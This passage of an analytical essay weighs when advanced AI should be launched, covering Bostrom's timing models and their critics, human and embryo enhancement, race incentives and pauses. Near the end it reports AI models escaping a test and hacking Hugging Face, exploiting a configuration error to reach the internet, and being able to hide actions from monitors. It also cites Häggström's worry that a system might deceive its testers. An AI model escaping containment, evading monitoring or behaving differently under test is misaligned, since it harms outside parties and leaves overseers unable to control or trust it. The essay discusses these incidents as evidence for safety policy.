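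Averages can also obscure who dies. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader pointed out that the basic model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He also thought that deliberately killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that a gain in life expectancy cannot by itself justify a launch.

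Some outcomes may be worse than death. Another reader feared that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models assign a failed launch a value of zero, so any real chance of such an outcome would lower the acceptable risk.

### What people want and whether they have agreed

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the models measure years and quality of life but leave out much of what people want. Parents want their children to have happy lives, and many people want the world not to end. Bostrom had argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He acknowledged that the wish for the world to survive needs a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

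These concerns cancel out only among people who are alive. Someone who hopes to have great-grandchildren has a reason to want a safer launch, and no concern for great-grandparents offsets it, because an earlier launch cannot help people who are already dead. A person-affecting view that counts the wishes of the living would therefore give future generations some indirect weight.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar criticism and calls Bostrom's remark that he is only exploring one perspective a "deniability clause". He blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future people. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because nobody fully controls the timing of AI and attempts to pause it could backfire. But he also sums up its practical lesson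 as moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down before full deployment. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom called the prediction plausible.

Häggström's other main objection is that nobody has consented to the launch. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. In the surgery analogy, the patient makes the decision and is the only person a failed operation kills, whereas a failed launch would also kill people who had refused it, including young people for whom waiting would have been better.

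Bostrom told Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that he expects the actual decision to come from imperfect processes. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström, because a surgeon who correctly predicts that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs permission to perform it.

A defender of haste replied to another reader that delay harms people too. The defender argued that someone who forcibly stops a surgeon from saving a patient harms the patient, and that a government that blocks a life-saving technology does something similar. The other reader distinguished withholding a possible future cure from exposing people to a new danger, as a factory does when it releases a carcinogen. Most law and ordinary morality treat such exposure as worse. Someone who accepts that distinction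 can want the cure as soon as possible and still require stronger consent for launching a superintelligence than for delaying it.

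## Whether human enhancement should come before AI

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks*, where he argued that people probably cannot permanently stop a feasible and profitable technology but can influence which technologies arrive first.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how soon they arrive. Suppose technology A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives, technology B has a 20% chance, and a safe A would prevent B's catastrophe. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving if A comes first, but a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) if B does. These chances stay the same if both technologies arrive ten years earlier.

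The safer order may not happen by itself. McAleese points out that engineers built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but still cannot generate electricity from controlled fusion. Computer hardware raises a similar problem. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought faster chips were probably bad on balance, partly because they let people build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works.

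Human enhancement could reduce the risk from dangerous technology if it made people better at handling it. It could also bring that risk sooner, since cleverer scientists can build weapons and AI faster.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky once wanted to hurry AI so that it would arrive before molecular nanotechnology, which he feared. This technology would build objects atom by atom and might produce self-copying machines. In *Major Technologies*, a message of January 1999, he predicted that its first uses would be "entirely destructive". Yudkowsky (1999) added that a fully developed version might let one side win without much fighting, but he expected the early versions to bring unstable competition and wars fought with half-finished weapons.

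Yudkowsky (2000) based a timetable on this fear in *The Plan to Singularity*. He defined the Singularity as the creation of an intelligence greater than human. At the rate of progress at the time, he expected nanotechnology around 2010 and AI around 2020, which would be ten years too late. But he thought money and programmers could easily speed up AI, and he set a target of 2010 for a self-improving AI, though he preferred 2005.

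He also considered enhancement but rejected it as too slow to arrive before nanotechnology. He guessed that people whose brains had been altered in childhood would begin to contribute in 2030, and that uploading, or copying a human mind onto a computer, would take until 2040. He added that supporters of uploading should not sabotage AI, because the infighting would make both less likely to arrive in time.

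In a mailing-list message of January 2001, Yudkowsky made the argument about order that Bostrom later used in *Superintelligence*: "Friendly AI", his term for a reliably benevolent system, would help with nanotechnology, but not the reverse. He added that nanotechnology would supply computers so powerful that anyone could create an AI without understanding it. He wrote humanity's chance of survival as a product:

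P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(its first builders succeed).

Haste raises the first factor, the chance that AI comes first, and probably lowers the third, the builders' chance of success. If it raised the first from 50% to 70%, it would be worthwhile only if the third, starting at, say, 50%, stayed above about 36%. The formula also gives humanity no chance if nanotechnology comes first. His plan from the year before was less absolute, since it included survival stations in space and an AI designed in advance to run on nanotechnological computers.

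The forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes another reason Bostrom gave for this order. A superintelligence would speed up the later stages of nanotechnology, so less time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences.

The deadline was wrong. Nobody has built nanotechnological weapons of this kind, and rushing to finish AI by 2010 would have meant accepting a serious risk to avoid a danger that still had not appeared sixteen years later. The argument about order could still be valid, but it depends on forecasts of two technologies, and an error in either forecast can reverse the advice.

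### The change of mind

Yudkowsky was already worrying about benevolence when he wrote the 2001 message. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he treated benevolence as a design problem, but he wrote that same year that he thought he knew how to solve it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and realized what they would have done. He had argued carefully for going ahead "at full speed" and tolerating the risk of a basic mistake. He now saw that good reasons for taking a risk don't reduce it. He concluded that the only rule that could have saved him in his ignorance was to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe.

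He also stopped comparing himself with rivals. Even the most careful project in the field is unsafe if the problem requires more care than any project has taken. In the essay, he mentions nanotechnology only in passing and does not withdraw the claim that a safe AI would help control it. He rejected his earlier haste but did not say he had been wrong about the order.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He expected making AI safe to take longer than building the first powerful system, so a team that insisted on safety would probably finish second and have no influence. Another reader answered that there is no point in arriving sooner with a plan that doesn't lead to a good outcome. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued that cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless rival can make sense, but that people tend to apply this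 argument in a biased way.

A hypothetical example supports Shulman. Suppose a careful team has a 20% chance of finishing first and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while its rivals' systems carry a 60% risk. The overall risk is 52%. If cutting corners raises the team's chance of winning to 60% and its own risk to 40%, the overall risk falls to 48%. But if its own risk rises to 50% instead, the overall risk rises to 54%. A team that slightly underestimates the danger of its shortcuts will wrongly conclude that it should race.

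One comment on the essay quotes a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on human intelligence enhancement, and would give away his ideas if someone spent at least $100 million a year on it. He thought humanity was not attentive enough to support such projects, while computers kept getting faster.

### Walker's case for better people

The philosopher Mark Walker argued for enhancement as a safety measure in *Ship of Fools* (2009). In a passage quoted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, he concedes that creating posthumans may be a very dangerous experiment but says it is "even more dangerous not to attempt it". He thinks a future with only ordinary humans will probably end in extinction, because technology is giving more people the means to do enormous harm, especially through biology.

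Walker compares three policies. Under "relinquishment", the world gives up dangerous fields such as genetic engineering. Under "steady as she goes", it develops them but does not use them to change people. Under the transhumanist policy, it also uses them to create people who are smarter and more virtuous. He thinks relinquishment would require the world to destroy knowledge and equipment that are already widespread, and compares it to the American ban on alcohol. The second policy leaves ordinary people with ever more powerful weapons. He thinks posthumans could hardly be more dangerous, because humans will soon be able to destroy civilization anyway.

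The New Atlantis replied that the argument is close to a tautology: if enhancement makes people wiser and better, wiser and better people will exist. Its critic also doubted that ordinary humans would recognize posthuman virtue, and suspected that posthumans would replace civilization instead of saving it. One of its readers objected that the wisest and kindest people alive do not run the world now, and Walker doesn't explain why creating more of them would put them in charge. Wise leaders would also need good detection systems, vaccines and police to stop a lone attacker, and ordinary people can build those too.

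Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, attacks the optimism behind transhumanism but reaches Walker's conclusion. He argues that transhumanists count the problems technology solves and forget the ones it creates. If engineers build machines to defend against self-copying nanomachines, people may call it progress, although the world will be only about as safe as it was before either existed. He also cites anthropological evidence that health declined for thousands of years after farming began. His claim of a 12- to 23-fold increase in categories of existential risk is less persuasive. It compares the 23 categories Bostrom listed with one or two before 1945, but the number of categories does not show how likely any of them is, and an author can raise it by dividing one danger into several.

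Verdoux accepts that enhancement would raise the chance of self-destruction, but he favours it because he thinks the alternatives would raise that chance more, mainly by driving research underground to amateurs with no safety equipment. He gives no estimate of either risk. His comparison, like Walker's, also leaves out a selective policy that would fund vaccines and disease monitoring, restrict the most dangerous experiments and proceed slowly with changes to people. Verdoux mentions differential development but expects it to miss dangers that nobody foresees, as happened with leaded petrol. This warning is fair, but it applies equally to altering the human genome.

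### Cleverer people or kinder people

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu drew nearly the opposite lesson about intelligence in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). They argued that it is much easier to do great harm than great good, since one person can kill many others in minutes but can rarely save as many. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, science would produce more powerful weapons, and knowledge of how to make them would spread until small groups or individuals could use them. A tiny minority of malicious people could then cause a catastrophe. They concluded that faster science makes the world more dangerous in this respect until there is an effective way to improve people's morals.

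By moral enhancement they meant strengthening altruism and the sense of fairness, which they believed had a partly biological basis. They thought there would be strong reasons to make moral enhancement compulsory if safe methods became available, but admitted that such methods might be a long way off. One of their examples was the hormone oxytocin, which had seemed to increase trust in a well-known experiment. Later studies have not reliably replicated that result, and some found that oxytocin made people favour their own group.

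The philosopher John Harris is their best-known critic. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he argues that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy virtue. He thinks reasoning and education already improve people morally. Prejudice, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which a clearer thinker is more likely to give up. Cognitive enhancement would therefore be a form of moral enhancement, and delaying it would deprive humanity of knowledge it needs to protect itself.

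Persson and Savulescu answered that a person who is kind by nature is no less free than one who has to struggle against cruelty. That seems right for a treatment that only strengthens sympathy. Their reply also covers cases where the problem is motivation, since a well-informed attacker may know that mass murder is wrong. In *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010), Elizabeth Fenton pointed out a different weakness. Moral enhancement would itself require great scientific advances, so anyone who holds science back until it arrives may never get it.

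Another problem with moral enhancement is that even a very effective treatment could leave hundreds of people who would destroy civilization given the chance. If one person in a million would do so, there are about 8,000 such people, and a treatment that reached everyone and changed nine in ten of them would leave 800. Moral enhancement could do more good where a few people make the decisions, as with nuclear weapons or the launch of a superintelligence, but those people would have to accept the treatment.

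Some authors would go further and edit the human germline, the genes that people pass on to their descendants. Taylor (2023), in *Biotechnology’s Potential Impact on the Cycles of Civilization*, blames the repeated collapse of civilizations on fear, anger, disgust, contempt and greed, which evolved among small bands of foragers. He thinks only germline editing could change such behaviour enough, although the history of eugenics makes him more cautious than Persson and Savulescu. Germline editing would take generations to change most of the population, so it could do little about a danger in the next few decades.

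### Smarter researchers for safer AI

Yudkowsky has reversed the order he recommended in 2000. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to advanced AI and suggest using the time to make some humans much smarter. They think researchers will have only one chance to get the first superintelligence right, and that the problem may be too hard for people of present ability. Under this plan, enhancement wouldn't have to outpace advanced AI development, because the halt would stop it.

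Bostrom has long had some sympathy for the underlying idea. He expected cognitive enhancement to speed up both AI and safety research, but to help safety more because he thought it depended more on foresight than on trial and error. McAleese also lists cognitive enhancement among the factors that could reduce the risk from AI.

Persson and Savulescu's concern applies here too. Smarter people might discover how to run dangerous systems on ordinary computers, which would make the ban much harder to enforce. The plan therefore depends on who receives the enhancement and what they choose to study. A hundred gifted people working on safety would help, but a general rise in ability would also help those who wanted to break the ban.

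Bostrom objects to a long halt mainly because of the harm to people alive today. At the current rate of about 62 million deaths a year, some 1.6 billion people would die during a 26-year halt. He also fears that a long halt could become permanent, and waiting for a generation of children to grow up would give it plenty of time to become normal.

Emulating human brains on computers might provide smarter minds without waiting for children to grow up. Some hope that emulations would keep human values and be easier to understand than AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom answered that humans are often not very nice, that a copy good enough to do useful work might still be missing something important, and that nobody knows how modified copies would behave. Research on emulation could also lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying a person.

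Even if emulation succeeded, the world might face a second transition when someone built a more advanced AI. Smart, fast emulations could make that transition safer, since the gap between the controllers and the machine would be smaller. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition but that the total effect of two transitions is unclear.

### How much embryo selection can do

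The only genetic method of enhancement that clinics already offer is embryo selection. In *in vitro* fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body. Parents can test the embryos and choose the one with the highest "polygenic score", a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The expected gain in IQ points over the average embryo is roughly

*i* × 15 × √(*r*²/2).

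Here *i* is the average gap, in standard deviations, between the best embryo in a group and the group's mean. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula divides by two because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do.

| Share of variation predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
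|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 16% | 4.9 points | 6.5 points | 10.6 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

The bottom row matches the estimates in Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which assumed a far better predictor than anyone had then. Five years later, Karavani and colleagues calculated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points.

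Predictors have improved since. The Guardian reported in 2024 that one American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising clients gains of more than six IQ points. Another, Herasight, claimed in 2025 that its score correlated at about 0.4 with measured intelligence, which corresponds to the middle row. Both figures come from companies that sell the service. The scores also work less well for people of non-European ancestry. Many patients have fewer than five usable embryos, and the highest-scoring one may not lead to a birth.

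A gain of about six IQ points is small for one child but has a larger proportional effect on the number of children with very high IQs. If the roughly 100,000 children born through IVF in the United States each year gained 6.5 points each, about 510 of them, rather than 135, would have an IQ above 145. Some 4,900 of the country's 3.6 million annual births would reach that level without selection, so universal selection in IVF would raise the national total by about 8%. For comparison, *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) found that each additional year of education raises IQ by about one to five points.

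### Lab-grown eggs, gene editing and brain implants

Larger gains would require many more embryos. Researchers have turned ordinary mouse cells into eggs that produced healthy pups, but they haven't done so with human cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard half their chromosomes. After fertilization, about 9% of the 82 eggs developed for around six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected clinical trials to be at least a decade away. Katsuhiko Hayashi, who leads much of the mouse work, also estimated in 2025 that his laboratory might produce human eggs from ordinary cells in about seven years.

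With such eggs, scientists could in principle select among embryos, make new eggs and sperm from the best embryos, and repeat the process without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 IQ points. Nobody has tested this in humans, so the first children born this way would suffer the effects of any mistake. Predictions based on present populations may fail for combinations of genes that no living person has.

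Gene editing works best when one faulty gene causes a disease. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare metabolic disorder with a gene editor they had designed for him in about six months. But intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most of which change it by a fraction of an IQ point. Scientists often don't know which variant in a region of DNA has the effect, so to raise intelligence they would have to make many edits in one embryo without damaging it. Most countries with laws on the subject also forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

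Brain implants could in principle enhance adults immediately, but present devices restore lost abilities, and none has made a healthy person a better scientist. Neuralink's first human implant, placed in January 2024, let a paralysed man move a computer cursor by thought. In 2023 researchers in California used an implant to help a woman who had lost her speech produce 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

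### The calendar

A child whose parents select an embryo in 2027 will be 25 in about 2053. The other genetic routes take longer, even with optimistic starting dates.

| Route | First used | First people aged 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Present embryo selection | 2027 | about 2053 |
| Selection with lab-grown eggs | 2032, on Hayashi's estimate | about 2058 |
| Editing many genes for intelligence | 2040, an invented date | about 2066 |

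Twenty-five is also young for a scientist. Many do their most important work in their late thirties, which the first of these children would reach around 2065.

Forecasts of AI, by contrast, have mostly moved earlier. McAleese recorded in 2022 that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI by 2041. In July 2026 their median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, when a child selected in 2027 would be about to start school.

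Some forecasts leave more time for enhancement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) sets a demanding standard for AGI: a system better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The median forecast was 2050 among experts, when the child would be about 22, and 2047 among superforecasters, when the child would be about 19. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. Combining the experts' answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so on their view the first selected children would more likely than not grow up before it arrived. They would still need time to learn the field and make progress in it.

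Starting an enhancement program five years earlier produces enhanced adults five years earlier, but once it has started, extra spending cannot make the children grow up faster. Such programs can easily start late. In 2000, Yudkowsky expected people modified as children to be contributing by 2030, so the modifications should have begun years ago. Rushing lab-grown eggs or edited embryos into clinics could also injure children and provoke a ban that would stop the research.

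A long program needs a stable world. The chance of permanent closure over 26 years is about 0.3% on the middle estimate of the annual hazard and 2.6% on the high one. A shorter disruption, such as a war or an economic collapse that closed the universities for twenty years, could also waste the advantage even if civilization recovered. The halt is the weakest part of the Yudkowsky and Soares plan. If it had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 59% chance of lasting 26 years. At 5% a year, that chance would fall to about 26%.

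Waiting could still be worthwhile, though perhaps not because of the enhanced children. With a launch risk of 20% today and an annual hazard of 0.1%, waiting 26 years raises humanity's chances, on the impersonal view, if the launch risk falls below about 18%. If ordinary safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year, it falls to about 5.3% by then, and smarter researchers could remove at most that remainder. If ordinary research lowers the risk by only 0.5% a year, about 17.6% remains, and nearly all the benefit of waiting would have to come from the smarter researchers. The case for enhancement first is therefore strongest for people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think researchers of present ability will make little progress.

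The person-affecting view is less favourable to waiting. About a fifth of the people now alive, and probably more as the population ages, would die during the 26 years. Even a risk-free launch in 2053 would then give people now alive no better chance of a greatly extended life than a launch today with a 20% risk. If today's risk were 50%, waiting would improve their chances only if it brought the risk below about 37%.

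AI may also close the window for human enhancement before most of the research produces results. A hostile superintelligence would end that research, along with all other human activity. A safe one could probably do the research far faster than human laboratories, and a scientist with ten or even sixty extra IQ points might have little to add. Someone who wants enhancement for its own sake would then gain more from a safe AI launch than from hurrying enhancement research. Hurrying it makes more sense if AI develops slowly, or if governments stop AI for several decades.

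## What speeding up and slowing down do in practice

In the timing models, speed changes only the launch date. The launch risk in Binder's and Bostrom's formulas falls as the years pass, however people spend them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) against the similar assumption that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a launch in 2030 would be more dangerous after four years of racing than after four years of careful work.

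### Why competitors cut corners

Suppose two companies are competing to build the first superintelligence. The winner's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it was thoroughly tested and a 20% chance if it wasn't. A company that skips the tests always beats one that doesn't. If both test or both skip, each has an even chance of winning. Each company values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. The table gives one company's expected score.

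| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 54 | 16 |
| **Company skips tests** | 80 | 48 |

Each company scores higher by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. So both skip them and get 48 each, although they would have got 54 each if both had tested.

The incentive to skip tests depends on how much each company dislikes losing. If both valued a rival's safe victory at 80 instead of 20, a company whose rival was testing would score 81 by testing too and 80 by skipping the tests. Developers who believe a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction will accept much more danger to prevent that victory.

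Precautions slow a company down even when it has no rival. In August 2026, OpenAI said that stricter security in its research had brought "great cost and delays". Safety research can also fall behind AI development. If researchers need two years to learn how to control each generation of AI and companies build a new generation every year, the researchers will be five years behind by the fifth generation. Amodei (2026) worries mainly about this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and wants companies to improve their systems more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

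Hurrying also helps rivals go faster. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not draw on American work. They train on the output of American systems, reuse methods that others have proven, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. An American company that hurries may therefore take extra risks and gain only a small lead.

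### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If people ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, they may stop listening to the people who gave the warnings. Badly written rules could add paperwork without reducing the serious risks. Campaigners could become violent, or AI companies could become defensive and sideline their own safety researchers.

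Other failures involve governments. A call for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where there could be less openness and more interest in destructive uses. Countries could cheat on a treaty, or go to war over accusations of cheating. A recession could make people see politics as a fight over limited resources. The pause could also become permanent, or leave the world exposed longer to other dangers that better AI might have reduced.

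The list is useful for designing a pause, but Bostrom gives no probabilities, so it can't show that pausing is worse than continuing. Racing can cause some of the same harms. It gives governments strong reason to involve the military, and an accident caused by haste could discredit the whole field. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign for a pause might still bring more money for safety research.

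One problem with a pause is that computing power accumulates, creating a "hardware overhang". If the computing power available for training doubles every year, a three-year ban on large training runs would leave developers with eight times as much as they had before. When the ban ended, they could make three years' worth of progress in one jump, and the world would have no chance to get used to the systems in between.

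The jump may be smaller than this suggests. ChinaTalk points out that each step in AI ability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a step took ten times as much, an eightfold increase would produce slightly less than one step. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips during a ban. In this example, the jump only returns developers to the level they would have reached without the ban, so the harm comes from its suddenness, not from reaching that level earlier.

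McAleese worries more that cheap hardware would let small teams, which inspectors would find harder to notice, build a superintelligence. He suggests that large companies could stay ahead by investing heavily in hardware, but admits this might bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Governments could instead slow chip production, though chipmakers have strong commercial reasons to resist this. Cloud companies could also refuse to rent large amounts of computing power to customers they don't trust.

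A pause could also hand the lead to less careful developers. According to ChinaTalk, this danger is smaller than many people believe. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. But the delay would not slow how fast models improve inside the American companies. Limits on computing power would, and ChinaTalk expects them to erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it. These are one newsletter's estimates, and a few successful thefts could make them wrong.

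The last danger comes from enforcement. A few inspectors could watch a few giant data centres, but if dangerous systems could run on ordinary computers, governments would have to watch almost everyone. Bostrom fears that this surveillance could lead towards totalitarian rule. Winning a race could also concentrate power, because the winner might control a superintelligence that nobody else could match.

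### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. It works poorly in a close race, and in early 2026 Bostrom thought it was unclear who was ahead.

Even a short lead could be valuable. If launching AGI as soon as it arrived carried a 20% risk, the rates of safety progress that led Bostrom to recommend a 1.3-year pause would reduce that risk to about 17% after six weeks, 14% after four months and 10.5% by the end of the pause. A developer with a four-month lead could therefore get nearly two-thirds of the benefit of the full pause. That benefit would disappear if a rival then caught up and launched a system with a 20% risk.

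The second kind is a national moratorium. It can last longer than one company's lead, but it brings the dangers of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A government could instead allow a launch once the system met a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but doubts that officials could define the standard precisely enough.

The third kind is an international prohibition, which closes off the places where work could continue but needs the strongest enforcement. Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement for a case in which American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced as they approached a dangerous system. Both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

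He advises hurrying towards AGI and then being ready to pause before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that developers will be able to stop at that point and can study the system safely while they wait.

### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 are a first test of both assumptions. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on hold for longer. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it said it wanted more evidence that its models would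 behave as intended before going ahead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite its main safety rules.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

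Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared the same month. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider international agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

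Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. This reaction fits Bostrom's warning that a call for a pause may deepen rivalry. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion, because he also wanted tighter limits on its access to advanced chips. Alberto concludes that the slowdown will not happen.

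On 30 November, Anthropic announced a small slowdown. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), so pressure from new investors had not prevented the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than a hundred other employees, but it continued smaller-scale research.

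*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. If ChinaTalk is right, the loss could be smaller, because Chinese developers would also wait longer for a new American model to learn from.

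The record doesn't prove that haste caused the summer's accidents, since careless engineering could have produced them at a slower pace. But in September, OpenAI found and fixed previously unknown flaws within weeks, and Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security problems. The companies could have done this kind of work before the pauses, but they had been training powerful models without finishing it.

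### Whether stopping before release is soon enough

Developers have now shown that they can stop voluntarily, but pauses of two to six weeks are weak evidence that anyone would wait 1.3 years, the length of Bostrom's longer pause. That is more than eleven times Anthropic's planned minimum. The longer pause would also be harder to keep, because the company would already have an extremely valuable system and its rivals would be about to build their own.

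The incidents are a more serious problem for Bostrom's advice, because the harm came before release. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, and it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Two groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, also found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. These events show that a laboratory can fail to contain the system it is studying, though none of them came close to ending civilization.

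Even a small risk of catastrophe during the study period greatly reduces the benefit of pausing. In the earlier variation on Binder's model, building advanced systems immediately and studying them for about thirty years gave a 96% chance of success. If keeping such systems in the laboratory adds a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, the best pause shrinks to about 17 months and the chance of success falls to 80%, hardly better than launching at once. The 2% figure is invented, and the incidents of 2026 cannot provide a real one. But if the real risk is close to 2% a year, a developer would do better to secure the laboratory before building the system than to build first and pause afterwards.

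Tests may also miss the danger. Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might hide its abilities or intentions from its testers. A system that recognizes a test could pass it and behave differently after release. He says research by Anthropic and others suggests that present systems are beginning to develop the awareness of their situation that such deception requires.

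Bostrom argues for hurrying to the capability because researchers learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from present models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also says there that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, much of the benefit that Bostrom expects from a late pause is available now, and developers have less reason to hurry towards more dangerous systems. Amodei now wants American law to require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before they use a model internally and before they release it.

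### AI as protection against other dangers

Proponents of the window argument also claim that humanity needs advanced AI to protect it from other dangers. Bostrom states this most directly, writing that "sufficiently advanced AI could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival". He expects a well-behaved superintelligence to help prevent wars and defend against new biological weapons.

The companies' own statements support staying ahead of particular rivals more than they support faster progress for everyone. OpenAI expects its models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", though in the same sentence he calls building it too fast "reckless". Both are mainly worried about AI that other people control, and faster progress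 brings that danger closer along with the defence.

Some protective work doesn't need faster progress. While OpenAI's most advanced training was on hold, its agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites and programs use, and Brotli's developers have since released updated versions. Companies could use existing models for this kind of work while delaying the next generation. However, attackers can use existing models too, and a rival's next model may find flaws that defenders using existing models miss.

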